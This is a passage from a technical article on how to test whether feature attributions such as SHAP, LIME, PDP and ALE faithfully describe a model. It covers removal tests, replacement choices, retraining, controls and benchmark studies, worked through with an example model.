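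This probably explains a poor result for SHAP in *OpenXAI*. For a logistic regression trained on home-equity credit data, SHAP had a PGI of 0.045, barely above the 0.039 for random scores and below the 0.076 for the model's slopes. Adding noise to features favors scores that match the slopes, but a SHAP value also depends on how far the feature is from its average. The effect of replacing a feature with its mean depends on that distance too, which is why marginal SHAP did well in Chen and colleagues' lending experiment, which used mean replacement.

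The amount of noise also matters. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) gives an example in which the model returns 1 if X1 is above 0 and ignores X2. At the point (2, 2), PGI does not give a clearly better score to the explanation that ranks X1 first. A small amount of noise almost never takes X1 below 0, so changing either feature leaves the output at 1. With more noise, the result is unstable.

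### Off-data inputs in the test

Removing features to test an attribution can create inputs unlike the data, just as an attribution method can. When mean replacement sets x1 to 0 while x2 is still 1, their difference is already 2.2 standard deviations from its mean. If a fitted model's output falls at that point, we can't tell from the fall alone whether the model has lost useful information or is just responding to a strange input.

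Petsiuk and colleagues met this problem with images. If they restored an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas, the classifier might label it a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges around the restored patches. For deletion they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The insertion and deletion curves therefore use different replacements, and this difference alone can make a method do well on one and badly on the other.

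Picard and colleagues measured how much the replacement for removed pixels affects the results by ranking more than 15 attribution methods for a standard image classifier with 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from any real ones, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to the original. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also favours deletion for this reason, and reports that sharply focused explanations did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion.

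Picard and colleagues found that the usual replacements made images less realistic as they removed more information, and none did well on both counts. For most replacements, the classifier still confidently predicted some class when the replacement filled the whole image. Their own method generates a fill that sets the activity in the classifier's last internal layer to zero. This improves the trade-off, but the fill is different for every model, which makes areas harder to compare between models.

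In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how a bad replacement can hide real differences. They used several methods to explain a transformer, a type of neural network, that classified breast scans, then removed the highest-scoring patches in four ways. One was to paint the patches a black far darker than anything in the scans. Another was attention masking, which makes the transformer leave them out of its calculations. With black patches, the deletion area was 0.355 for random order and between 0.346 and 0.358 for the methods, so the explanations looked almost worthless. With attention masking, it was 0.512 for random order and 0.336 for the two best methods.

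The top-ranked method also changed with the replacement, but the two leading methods never differed by more than 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlapped. The gap between the methods and random order is the stronger result. It suggests preferring a replacement that keeps the output high for longer when features are removed in random order. If random removal ruins the prediction almost at once, a good ranking is hard to distinguish from a bad one. Attention masking is unavailable for tree ensembles and most other models of tabular data, so analysts using those models still have to choose a replacement value.

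### Retraining after removal

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, removes the highest-scoring features from the training and test cases, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model has learned from inputs with the same gaps, a large loss of accuracy should mean that the removed features carried information, not that the test inputs were unlike those the model was trained on. According to Poolpol and colleagues' summary, several popular attribution methods for images did about as badly as random rankings in this test.

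The main objection is that ROAR tests what information the data contain, while an attribution is supposed to describe a particular model. The example model shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the true outcome equals the model's output, and ROAR removes whole columns in the order of each ranking. The table gives the squared error of the best new model at each stage. Here a larger area is better.

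| Columns removed | Marginal ranking | Conditional ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Area | 1.70 | 3.07 |

Random order has an average area of 2.03, so the marginal ranking again does worse than chance. Once x1 is removed, the new model learns to use x2, and its error stays low until x2 is removed too. The original model never used x2. ROAR's result correctly shows which features a new model needs, but it doesn't show that the marginal scores misreport the original model.

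A retrained model can also learn to predict the label from the pattern of gaps. Suppose an attribution method always gives its highest score to the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. Once those words are removed, the retrained model could tell positive reviews from negative ones by the position of the gap alone. Its accuracy would stay high, so the test would score the method poorly no matter how important the removed words had been.

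To make the gaps hard to see, ROAD ("remove and debias") fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It tests the original model without retraining, which takes much less computation and ensures that the test measures the model being explained. However, filling a pixel from its neighbours is a form of conditional replacement. The equivalent for a table would predict the missing value from the other columns, which in the example favours the conditional ranking. ROAD therefore reduces the off-data problem but is not neutral between the two kinds of SHAP.

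F-Fidelity is a later compromise between ROAR and ROAD. It briefly trains a copy of the model on inputs with random gaps, then runs the removal test on that copy with similar gaps. Because the random gaps don't depend on the attribution, their pattern cannot reveal the answer to the copy, and one copy serves for every method under test. But the copy is still a different model. If the example model were trained with x1 sometimes missing, it would learn to use x2 instead, and the test would then lower the score of an attribution that correctly reports that the original ignores x2. An analyst should at least check that the copy agrees with the original on complete inputs, but the example shows that this is not enough, because two models can agree on the real data and still rely on correlated features in different proportions.

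### Redundancy and interaction

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. For the earlier applicant with both a past default and a bankruptcy, removing either one alone leaves the refusal in place. Suppose a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. When features are removed singly, attribution scores of 0 and 0 have an infidelity of 0, the best possible value, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have an infidelity of 0.25. The explanation that neither reason mattered therefore does better on this test. Removing both features together reverses the result, giving the zeros an infidelity of 1 and the scores of 0.5 an infidelity of 0.

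Interactions cause the opposite error. In the example model with mean replacement, removing one feature at a time counts the product of x3 and x4 twice, once for each feature, while marginal SHAP splits it between them. Marginal SHAP therefore has an infidelity above 0 on single removals, even though its values are exact.

Faithfulness correlation shows how much the number of features removed together can matter. These are the results for every set of the given size in the example model:

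| Features removed together | Marginal SHAP, mean replacement | Conditional SHAP, mean replacement | Marginal SHAP, conditional-mean replacement | Conditional SHAP, conditional-mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.91 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

Conditional SHAP scores −0.91 when the test removes one feature and 0.85 when it removes two, although the replacement values match the method in both cases. Conditional SHAP gives x1 and x2 high attributions because each carries a lot of information about the output. But removing only one of them loses almost no information, because the test fills it in from the other. An analyst who tested only single features would therefore reject attributions that do well when pairs are removed.

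Yeh and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms between removing small sets of features, which tests their individual importance, and removing large sets, which tests their combined importance. For images, they remove whole squares instead of scattered pixels, because a classifier can recover a missing pixel from its neighbours. For tables, an analyst can remove correlated columns as a group.

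A deletion curve removes features together, but only in the sets that its ranking produces. With four features it tests five of the 16 possible sets, and with 30 it tests 31 of about a billion. The default and the bankruptcy would appear together on the curve only if the attribution ranked them next to each other. Adding a sufficiency test helps, because keeping only the default would preserve the refusal.

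Redundancy can also spread across many features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features extracted from a language model's internal activity. When the experiment inserted a sentiment into the text, the attributions scored 0.79 at identifying the features involved, where guessing scores 0.5. When it deleted the sentiment, they scored about 0.52, although the model registered the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs. The paper suggests that deletion shifts the activity of many features slightly, so none stands out. If removing a feature has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that no feature carries the information.

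### Attributions optimised for the test

If a small deletion area counts as faithfulness, one can search for the attribution with the smallest area. Møller and colleagues do this for image classifiers by training a second network to produce the scores while the classifier stays fixed. In each training step they choose a random number k, keep only the k highest-scoring pixels and reward the second network if the classifier's output stays close to the original. Over many steps this maximises the insertion area. The trained network produces attributions for a new image in a single pass, and these scored higher on average than those of the methods they compared it with.

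They also prove that this gives the best set of features of every size when each best set contains the best smaller ones. Interactions can violate this condition. If the coefficient of x1 in the example model were 0.4 instead of 2, the best single feature to keep would be x1, with an output of 0.4, but the best pair would be x3 and x4, with an output of 1. No ranking can have x1 first and also have x3 and x4 as its top two. With mean replacement, the largest insertion area comes from ranking x3 and x4 above x1, even though restoring x3 alone does not change the output.

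Once someone has optimised an attribution for a removal test, a high score on that test is no longer independent evidence that the attribution is faithful. The optimised attribution also depends on the test's assumptions. An optimiser that used conditional-mean replacement on the original example model could rank x2 second, although the model ignores it. It could also return the order x3, x1, x2, x4, which has the same deletion area of 1.325, so even a perfect score doesn't determine the ranking. Møller and colleagues ran other checks, including one that scrambles the classifier's parameters to see whether the explanations change. An analyst can also repeat the removal test with replacement values that the optimiser never used.

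Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, criticise an earlier method, DiffIG, for steering its explanations with a network trained to predict the score used to test them. In DiffIG's published experiments, the method kept 96% to 99% of its best score without this steering. The gain therefore seems to have come mostly from a simpler part of the method, which averages explanations over several paths. In their own comparison, Kavak and Wachinger fill removed pixels with the dataset's average colour. A black fill would have favoured the methods that measure importance relative to a black image.

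### Language models

An analyst can delete a word from a text without inventing a value to replace it. *TabSHAP* (2026) uses deletion to explain a language model that reads table records as text. It deletes whole entries, such as a person's age and its label, in order of their scores and tracks the probability of the original prediction, with deletion in random order as a control. However, a record with missing entries or a sentence with missing words can still be unlike anything the model usually reads.

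Some tests therefore remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a pair of such measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, and Soft-NC removes it with that probability. If D is the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the change, and D₀ is the distance when the test blanks out the whole input, then

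Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC = D / D₀

Higher is better for both. The first is high when the chosen words alone preserve the prediction, and the second is high when removing them changes it.

Soft-NS and Soft-NC remove different amounts of text for different attribution methods. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0. The second method's scores are the squares of the first's, so both methods rank the words identically. Yet Soft-NS keeps an average of 1.6 words for the first method and 0.96 for the second. The first will usually preserve the prediction better simply because more of the text is left. It also has an advantage on Soft-NC, which removes more words for it.

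Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that the average score equals a target share π. The test then keeps the same expected number of words for every method. In the example, the two methods would get identical results. Repeating the test for many values of π gives a curve that shows whether a method finds a few words that are enough on their own or a wider set that the model depends on. In experiments with two open language models, Llama and Mistral, no method was consistently best on the corrected Soft-NS, while Huang and Chan's own method did well on the corrected Soft-NC.

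Huang and Chan also distinguish two versions of the test, which differ in how a language model can respond to missing words. In the normal version, the model can shift its attention to the remaining words, which may contain the same information. In the second, they hold the attention fixed at its original pattern, so the result mostly reflects the content of the missing words. An attribution with no errors in its scores could do well in one version and badly in the other, because only the first lets the model compensate freely.

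Equalising the number of words only approximately equalises information. Removing "not" from a film review can reverse its meaning, while removing "the" usually changes nothing, but the correction counts each as one word.

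## Checking that a faithfulness test can tell good scores from bad

A removal test produces a score even when the test doesn't work, and that score can be misleading. For the example model, a deletion test rated marginal SHAP's accurate ranking below a random order. Removal tests therefore need checking on attributions whose quality is already known.

Comparing several faithfulness measures doesn't show which to believe. Sarpong and Commey summarise work by Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who found that popular measures correlate only weakly. The attribution method that scored best on one measure often scored worst on another, and some results depended heavily on undocumented settings. Sarpong and Commey advise analysts to report several measures and where they disagree. But if some of those measures give bad explanations good scores, adding them makes the evidence worse. An analyst can test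 a measure by checking whether it gives a deliberately damaged attribution a lower score, or by using it to score explanations of a model whose workings are known.

### Damaging an attribution by a known amount

Selbæk and Hammer used PDP, ALE, SHAP and LIME to explain four kinds of model on 13 real datasets. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, showing the feature's contribution at each of its values. They then damaged the curves in two ways. The first added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times that of the curve. The second shuffled the curve's values, which keeps the same numbers but attaches them to the wrong feature values. In the example model, the curve for x1 is 2·x1, so a shuffled version might give x1 = 1 a contribution of −3.

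They damaged the explanations rather than the data because noisier data would also change the correct explanation. For each damaged version, they recorded how often a measure gave the intact explanation the better score, which would happen half the time by guessing.

| Measure | Average | Shuffled | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
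| Reconstruction | 0.967 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| Infidelity | 0.738 | 0.347 | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 |
| Sparseness | 0.346 | 0.291 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 |
| Complexity | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 |

Reconstruction, Selbæk and Hammer's own test, measures how well the summed curves reproduce the model's outputs. It did slightly worse than faithfulness correlation, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

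The sparseness and complexity measures gave the damaged explanation the better score about two thirds of the time. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate the credit on a few features, and Selbæk and Hammer suggest that noise often concentrates it by inflating some features' scores at random. In the example model, scores of 0, 3, 0 and 0 would add up to the correct total and be as concentrated as possible, but they would give all the credit to the one feature the model doesn't use. These measures can help in judging whether an explanation is easy to read, but a good score on them is not evidence of faithfulness.

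Max-sensitivity did well, but it doesn't measure faithfulness either. It measures how much the scores change when the input moves slightly, and both kinds of damage make the curves jagged. It could miss damage that leaves the curves smooth. For instance, swapping the curves of x1 and x2 would give each feature the other's scores without changing max-sensitivity. A measure can therefore pass this experiment and still miss other serious errors.

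Selbæk and Hammer likewise say that their experiment may favour some measures over others, because they damaged curves and three of the six measures use scores derived from those curves. Damaging the individual scores before smoothing them into curves might have ordered the measures differently. They consider the failures more conclusive than the successes, because a measure that rates a shuffled explanation above the intact one is not measuring faithfulness.

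### Why infidelity missed the shuffled curves

Infidelity detected noise better as the noise grew, but it usually gave the shuffled curves a better score than the intact ones. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because shuffling preserves the sizes of the contributions, which largely determine infidelity when the changes to the input are small.

The example model shows how this can happen. The infidelity test added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the inputs, so the ideal score for a feature is its slope. The slope of x1 is always 2, but its contribution is 2·x1. If an analyst enters contributions in place of slopes, the part of infidelity due to x1 averages 0.04 × E(2·x1 − 2)² = 0.32. Shuffling them leaves this at 0.32, because the contributions keep the same spread and the slope is the same everywhere. Adding noise with the same standard deviation as the contributions raises it to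 0.48.

Shuffling the contributions can even improve the result. If a curve rises and then levels off, the largest contributions occur where the slope is smallest, so shuffling them brings them closer to the slopes on average. Many real effects level off, which may be why infidelity did worse than guessing.

The test does detect the damage if it instead replaces one feature at a time with its mean and compares the fall in output with the SHAP value. Infidelity in the example model then averages 0.125 over all cases, and shuffling each feature's scores among the cases raises it to 2.63. The failure therefore seems to come from combining contributions with small random changes, so an analyst should check the exact version of the measure she plans to use.

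### Checks on the reconstruction test

Selbæk and Hammer also checked whether their test could give a good score to a worthless explanation. The reconstruction had an average R² of 0.80 with intact SHAP curves, but R² fell to −0.42 when the curves were shuffled, which is worse than always predicting the model's average output.

In another check, they left out the explanations. They grouped cases by the value of each feature, averaged the model's outputs within each group and used these averages as curves. With a weight fitted to each curve, this control reached an R² of 0.781. Under the same procedure, PDP, ALE and SHAP reached between 0.805 and 0.823, while LIME reached 0.762, below the control. Most of an R² of 0.8 can therefore be obtained without any attribution method, which makes such a score less impressive than it would look on its own.

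They also warn against a version of the test that cannot detect bad SHAP values. It predicts the output for a new case by adding up the SHAP values of each nearby case and averaging the totals. Each total equals the model's output for that case minus its average output, however the credit is divided among the features. Invented scores with the same totals would therefore give the same predictions.

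### Measures applied to decision trees

In an earlier experiment, reported in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) started from explanations that should have been perfect. They trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number calculated from how many of each shape an image contained. A tree reaches its prediction by checking one pixel at a time, so they gave credit to the pixels checked on each image's path through the tree. They calculated how much credit each pixel received using impurity, a measure of how mixed the training outcomes are at a split.

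They then applied four faithfulness measures to 2,000 images with black backgrounds and 2,000 with textured ones. The faithfulness estimate in the table is a correlation computed by changing one region at a time, and region perturbation is a removal test that changes whole regions in order of importance.

| Measure | Value they treat as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
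| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

They concluded that none of the measures was reliable enough for real use. However, the low scores may be partly due to the explanations. Suppose a tree refuses any applicant with a past default, then checks the remaining applicants for a bankruptcy. For an applicant with both, the path contains only the default. A tree that checked for bankruptcy first would make the same decisions, but its path would contain only the bankruptcy. A measure that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two trees, so it cannot score each tree's own path as perfect and every other explanation as wrong.

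Exact scores don't always receive a perfect result either, as the faithfulness correlation of 0.94 for marginal SHAP in the example model showed.

The difference between the backgrounds is stronger evidence. Blacking out pixels barely changes an image that is mostly black, but it creates strange inputs when the background is textured. The researchers built the explanations the same way for both sets, yet three of the four measures were much worse with textured backgrounds. This supports the concern that removal tests partly measure how a model responds to inputs unlike its training data.

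### Additive models with known contributions

Researchers can also test an attribution directly, without a faithfulness measure, by explaining a model whose formula is known. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) distinguishes this from two other kinds of reference answer. People can mark the features they consider important, but this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Researchers can also build a dataset in which a good model ought to use certain features, but a trained model may use others. Only the known formula guarantees an answer about the model itself.

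Carmichael and Scheirer used models that add up several parts, each depending on one feature or a small group of features. The value of each part is its true contribution to the output. They generated 2,000 formulas of this kind, with up to 1,024 independent features and interactions of up to three features. They also fitted additive models to real data, some with smooth curves and others with a separate small neural network for each part.

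An interaction's true contribution belongs to a group of features, but attribution methods score each feature separately. The MatchEffects algorithm therefore adds up the scores within each group before comparing them with the true contribution. In the example model, it would compare the sum of the scores for x3 and x4 with the product x3·x4. If that product were 1, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 would pass, but so would 100 and −99, so this part of the test cannot show whether the split is reasonable.

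The next table gives their errors on real data as cosine distances. A distance of 0 means the scores are in the right proportions, and a distance of 1 means they are unrelated to the true contributions.

| Dataset and model | PDP | LIME | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston housing, networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
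| COMPAS, curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO credit, curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO credit, networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST digits, networks | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Marginal SHAP gets near-perfect results largely because of the reference answer chosen. For an additive model, a feature's exact marginal SHAP value is its contribution minus that contribution's average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. Conditional SHAP also assigns credit to correlated features, which is an error under this test. In the example model, the conditional SHAP scores of 1.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 would have a cosine distance of 0.18 from the true contributions, even though they are exact conditional values.

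LIME is at a disadvantage too. It reports slopes, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiply by the feature's value to get contributions. This works for straight lines but not for curves. If a feature contributes x² and its value is 1, the slope is 2, so even a correct slope gives a contribution of 2 instead of 1.

On the synthetic formulas, every method's error grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions. For marginal SHAP, this must be an estimation problem, because the exact values within a group always add up to the group's contribution minus its average, however complicated the interaction. When there are many features, the software can examine only a sample of the feature sets.

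The methods also failed to return an explanation for many of the formulas. Marginal SHAP succeeded on 91%, PDP on 82%, conditional SHAP on 40% and LIME on 39%. Some failures occurred because a method changed an input to a value that made the formula undefined, for example by requiring the logarithm of a negative number. LIME's average error fell as the number of features grew, only because the average left out the harder formulas, on which LIME had failed.

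Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether contributions that add up to the right output tend to be right individually. The rank correlation between these two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the real-data models, so a correct total did not reliably indicate correct individual contributions.

### Errors that come from a badly trained model

A known formula is less useful for testing attributions when the model being explained was trained to imitate it. If an attribution disagrees with the formula, either the attribution is wrong or the model learned something else. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) calls this the blame problem.

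An early attempt to avoid this problem scored explanations only for correct predictions. Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, generated strings of symbols from grammatical rules. A string was positive if its construction used one of the rules more than a set number of times, and the symbols produced by that rule were the correct explanation. They found that explanations became more accurate as the classifiers did. But a classifier can give the right answer for the wrong reason, so scoring only correct predictions does not remove the problem.

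The same difficulty affects a study of steelmaking that includes ALE. In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) simulated an electric arc furnace and calculated how strongly each input, such as arc power, affected the steel's carbon content. They trained models on the simulated data with increasing noise in the inputs, then compared these true slopes with SHAP, LIME, two methods based on the models' slopes, and a local version of ALE that averages over ten similar cases.

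The scores for ALE and the slope methods generally fell as noise made the models less accurate, although a little noise raised them. SHAP and LIME scored poorly even without noise. Since the reference answer describes the furnace rather than the model, a falling score may only mean that the model learned the furnace badly.

Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours methods that measure slopes. It can also give exact SHAP values a low score. To put all methods on one scale, it multiplies each method's output by the feature's value, then rescales the results within each case to run from 0 to 1. The multiplication turns a slope into a contribution, but a SHAP value is already a contribution. For the example model at x = (−1, 1, 1, 1), the exact marginal SHAP values would score 0.36 out of 1, below the 0.55 or so that they found for random data. Without the multiplication, the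 same values would score 0.996. The study is therefore poor evidence that SHAP misreports models.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, separated the two kinds of error more directly. For each task, they set the weights of one neural network by hand so that it followed a known rule exactly, and trained another on data produced by the same rule. Any error on the handmade network must come from the attribution method or the reference answer. The table shows mean squared errors for the handmade network first and the trained one second. Shapley sampling estimates SHAP values by sampling feature orders.

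| Task | Trained network's prediction error | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| Output depends on a feature being zero | 1.100 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.000 / 0.247 |
| Interaction | 0.032 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.099 / 0.104 |
| Logical AND | 0.001 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.064 / 0.072 |

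On the task where a zero matters, all three methods were exact for the handmade network, so their errors on the trained network came from poor training. Those errors varied greatly across the five training runs. On the interaction task, the errors were almost the same for both networks, so training was not the main cause. Part of the error may come from the reference answers, which Lee and colleagues obtained by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. In the example model, setting either x3 or x4 to zero lowers the output by 1, so exact SHAP values of 0.5 each would count as wrong.

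The AND task also reveals an estimation error. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, but on the handmade network Shapley sampling had an error of 0.010 and KernelSHAP had an error of 0.355, probably because KernelSHAP sampled too few feature sets. The trained network reproduced the rule almost perfectly, but its attribution errors differed from those of the handmade network. This is probably because the training data contained only the values 1 and −1, and so did not determine what the network should return when a method replaced an input with 0.

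Handmade networks can also be misleadingly difficult. When features cancelled each other out, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handmade network but 0.060 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that their construction pushed the internal slopes to zero, while training spread the same behaviour over many units. They therefore offer the benchmark as a set of unit tests, not a ranking of methods.

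### Taking the reference answer from the trained model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid the blame problem by measuring the reference answer on the trained model. For tabular data, they restrict each feature to values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, then lower one feature by one step and record how far the model's output falls. The training data cover the whole grid, so the altered case is still an ordinary combination of values. Even a poor model can be tested in this way. One of their classifiers, for time series, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 0.63.

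This answers the question of blame but does not settle which dependence to measure. A one-step change measures the local slope. In the example model at x = (1, 1, 1, 1), the falls would be in the proportions 2, 0, 1 and 1, while the marginal SHAP values are 2, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. One of the paper's measures scales both sets to add up to 1 and sums the smaller of the two values for each feature, so exact SHAP values would score 0.83 instead of 1. The abstract reports significant limitations in nine widely used methods, but some of SHAP's shortfall may come from this mismatch between local slopes and SHAP values.

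When the reference answer comes from the data, a benchmark should include the highest accuracy any model could reach. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports that label noise limits accuracy to about 84% on two of its synthetic tasks. A network with 83% accuracy on those tasks has learned nearly everything it could. Errors in the attributions for a network with 65% accuracy would be hard to interpret, because that network has not learned all it could.

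### A minimum set of controls

An analyst who uses a faithfulness test should run at least four controls: a random ranking, shuffled scores, a known model and a second replacement value.

The random ranking shows whether the order of the features matters at all. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) includes such a baseline, with scores drawn from a normal distribution. One case is rarely enough, because a random ranking can do well by chance. In the example model with mean replacement, four of the 24 possible orders achieve the best deletion area, so a random ranking would match the marginal ranking a sixth of the time. The analyst should use many cases and report how much the random results vary.

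The second control shuffles each feature's scores among the cases. Features that usually score highly still do, but the scores no longer match their cases. If the real scores do no better than the shuffled ones, the test provides no evidence that the real scores describe individual predictions. It may show only that they identify the features that matter in general. Shuffling scores among the features of a single case is less informative for a ranking test, because it just produces another random ranking.

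An analyst should run the known model through the same software as the real one, with the same settings. She can keep the real feature columns, which preserves their correlations, and replace the trained model with a simple formula that includes an interaction. She then knows which features the formula ignores and in which direction the others act. Selbæk and Hammer now use this kind of control to guard against the reversed LIME coefficients described earlier. Lee and colleagues used it to find a mistake in the Captum library's version of DeepLIFT, a method for explaining neural networks. The error on one task fell from 62.9 to zero once they applied the method as its designers had recommended.

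Repeating the test with a second replacement value shows whether the result depends on the first. Møller and colleagues used two kinds of replacement to evaluate their attributions because they expected the choice to affect the scores. For tabular data, an analyst could replace values first with the mean and then with draws from similar cases. If the same attribution scores better both times, the choice between those replacements does not explain the result. If the ranking reverses, as it does for marginal and conditional SHAP in the example model, the analyst should report both results and rely on the replacement that matches her question.

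## How the methods compare across models and datasets

Studies that compare these methods on real models often rank SHAP at or near the top. But the ranking varies between studies, especially for SHAP and LIME, depending on how correlated the features are and how the researchers changed them. Few of the studies include permutation importance, which measures error over a whole dataset and doesn't give a score for a single prediction.

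### Rebuilding a model's outputs from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer published the widest comparison in September 2026, using 13 real and nine synthetic datasets. On each, they trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to predict the model's outputs from the explanation alone.

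PDP and ALE give one curve per feature. SHAP and LIME give scores for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer turned those scores into curves. For each feature, they sorted the training cases into 20 groups by the feature's value and averaged its scores within each group. Before averaging, they converted LIME's slopes into contributions. To predict the model's output for a new case, they added the model's average output to the values of all the curves for that case. R² measures how much of the variation in the model's outputs on unseen cases these predictions reproduce.

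| Method | R² with the curves simply added | R² with a fitted weight for each curve |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

When the curves were simply added, SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, while the difference between ALE and PDP could easily be chance. LIME gained most from the fitted weights, so its curves had roughly the right shapes but the wrong sizes, as expected from its small coefficients. The conversion into curves doesn't explain LIME's low score, because R² was only 0.463 when Selbæk and Hammer skipped it and averaged the predictions of LIME's own surrogates for nearby cases.

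The weights also reduced SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of that lead came from PDP curves that were too steep or too flat.

### Why SHAP's lead depends on correlation

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves approximates the model at least as well as any other sum of one-feature curves, so SHAP can at best match PDP. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP every time, by 0.005 on average.

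Correlation between inputs can put SHAP ahead of PDP. Suppose x3 and x4 in the example model were jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0. Their PDP curves would stay flat, because a PDP pairs each value of x3 with every value of x4, and the effects cancel. The model's PDP curves would together reproduce only 69% of the output's variance, all of it from x1. The marginal SHAP value of x3 would be (x3·x4 − 0.9)/2. In the data, a high x3 usually comes with a high x4, so averaging these SHAP values at each x3 gives the curve 0.45 × (x3² − 1). With the matching curve for x4, the SHAP curves would reproduce 99% of the variance.

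SHAP gains here because the averaging step uses real cases and so reflects which values occur together. Selbæk and Hammer argue that the averaging doesn't account for SHAP's lead, since their control without any explanation did worse than SHAP. That result shows that averaging alone is not enough, but it doesn't rule out that averaging helps SHAP more than PDP, which skips the step.

Correlation between features harms PDP more for some models than for others. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85 between every pair of features, the PDP curves reproduced the two kinds of tree ensemble well, with an R² of 0.885 and 0.905. They did much worse for the neural network (0.541) and the support vector machine (0.623). Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it, that smooth models give more extreme outputs far from the data than trees do. They also left one real dataset out of the averages,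 including PDP's 0.702, because the PDP curves failed so badly for its support vector machine that this one result would have dominated them.

An analyst can use the fitted weights to check whether correlation is distorting a model's PDP curves. With independent features, the weights lowered R² slightly for random forests and changed it by less than half a percent for every other kind of model. At a correlation of 0.85, they raised it by 59% for the neural network. If the weights clearly raise R² on held-out data, the curves may be misleading.

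### What the rebuilding test misses

A sum of one-feature curves cannot express an interaction, so detecting one doesn't improve a method's score in this test. In the original example model, PDP, ALE, marginal SHAP and LIME without bins all produce the same curves, 2·x1 for x1 and a flat line for every other feature, so all four would have an R² of 0.80. SHAP also gives x3 and x4 non-zero scores in individual cases, but this doesn't raise its R².

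The test also can't show that an explanation attributes the output to the right features when several carry the same information. The averaged conditional SHAP values give the curves 1.19·x1 and 0.9·x2, which would have an R² of 0.77 although the model never uses x2. Even an explanation with no effect for x1 and a curve of 1.8·x2 would reach 0.65.

A high R² therefore shows that the curves predict the model's output well on ordinary data, but testing whether the model responds to a particular feature requires changing that feature and running the model.

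### SHAP and LIME in removal tests

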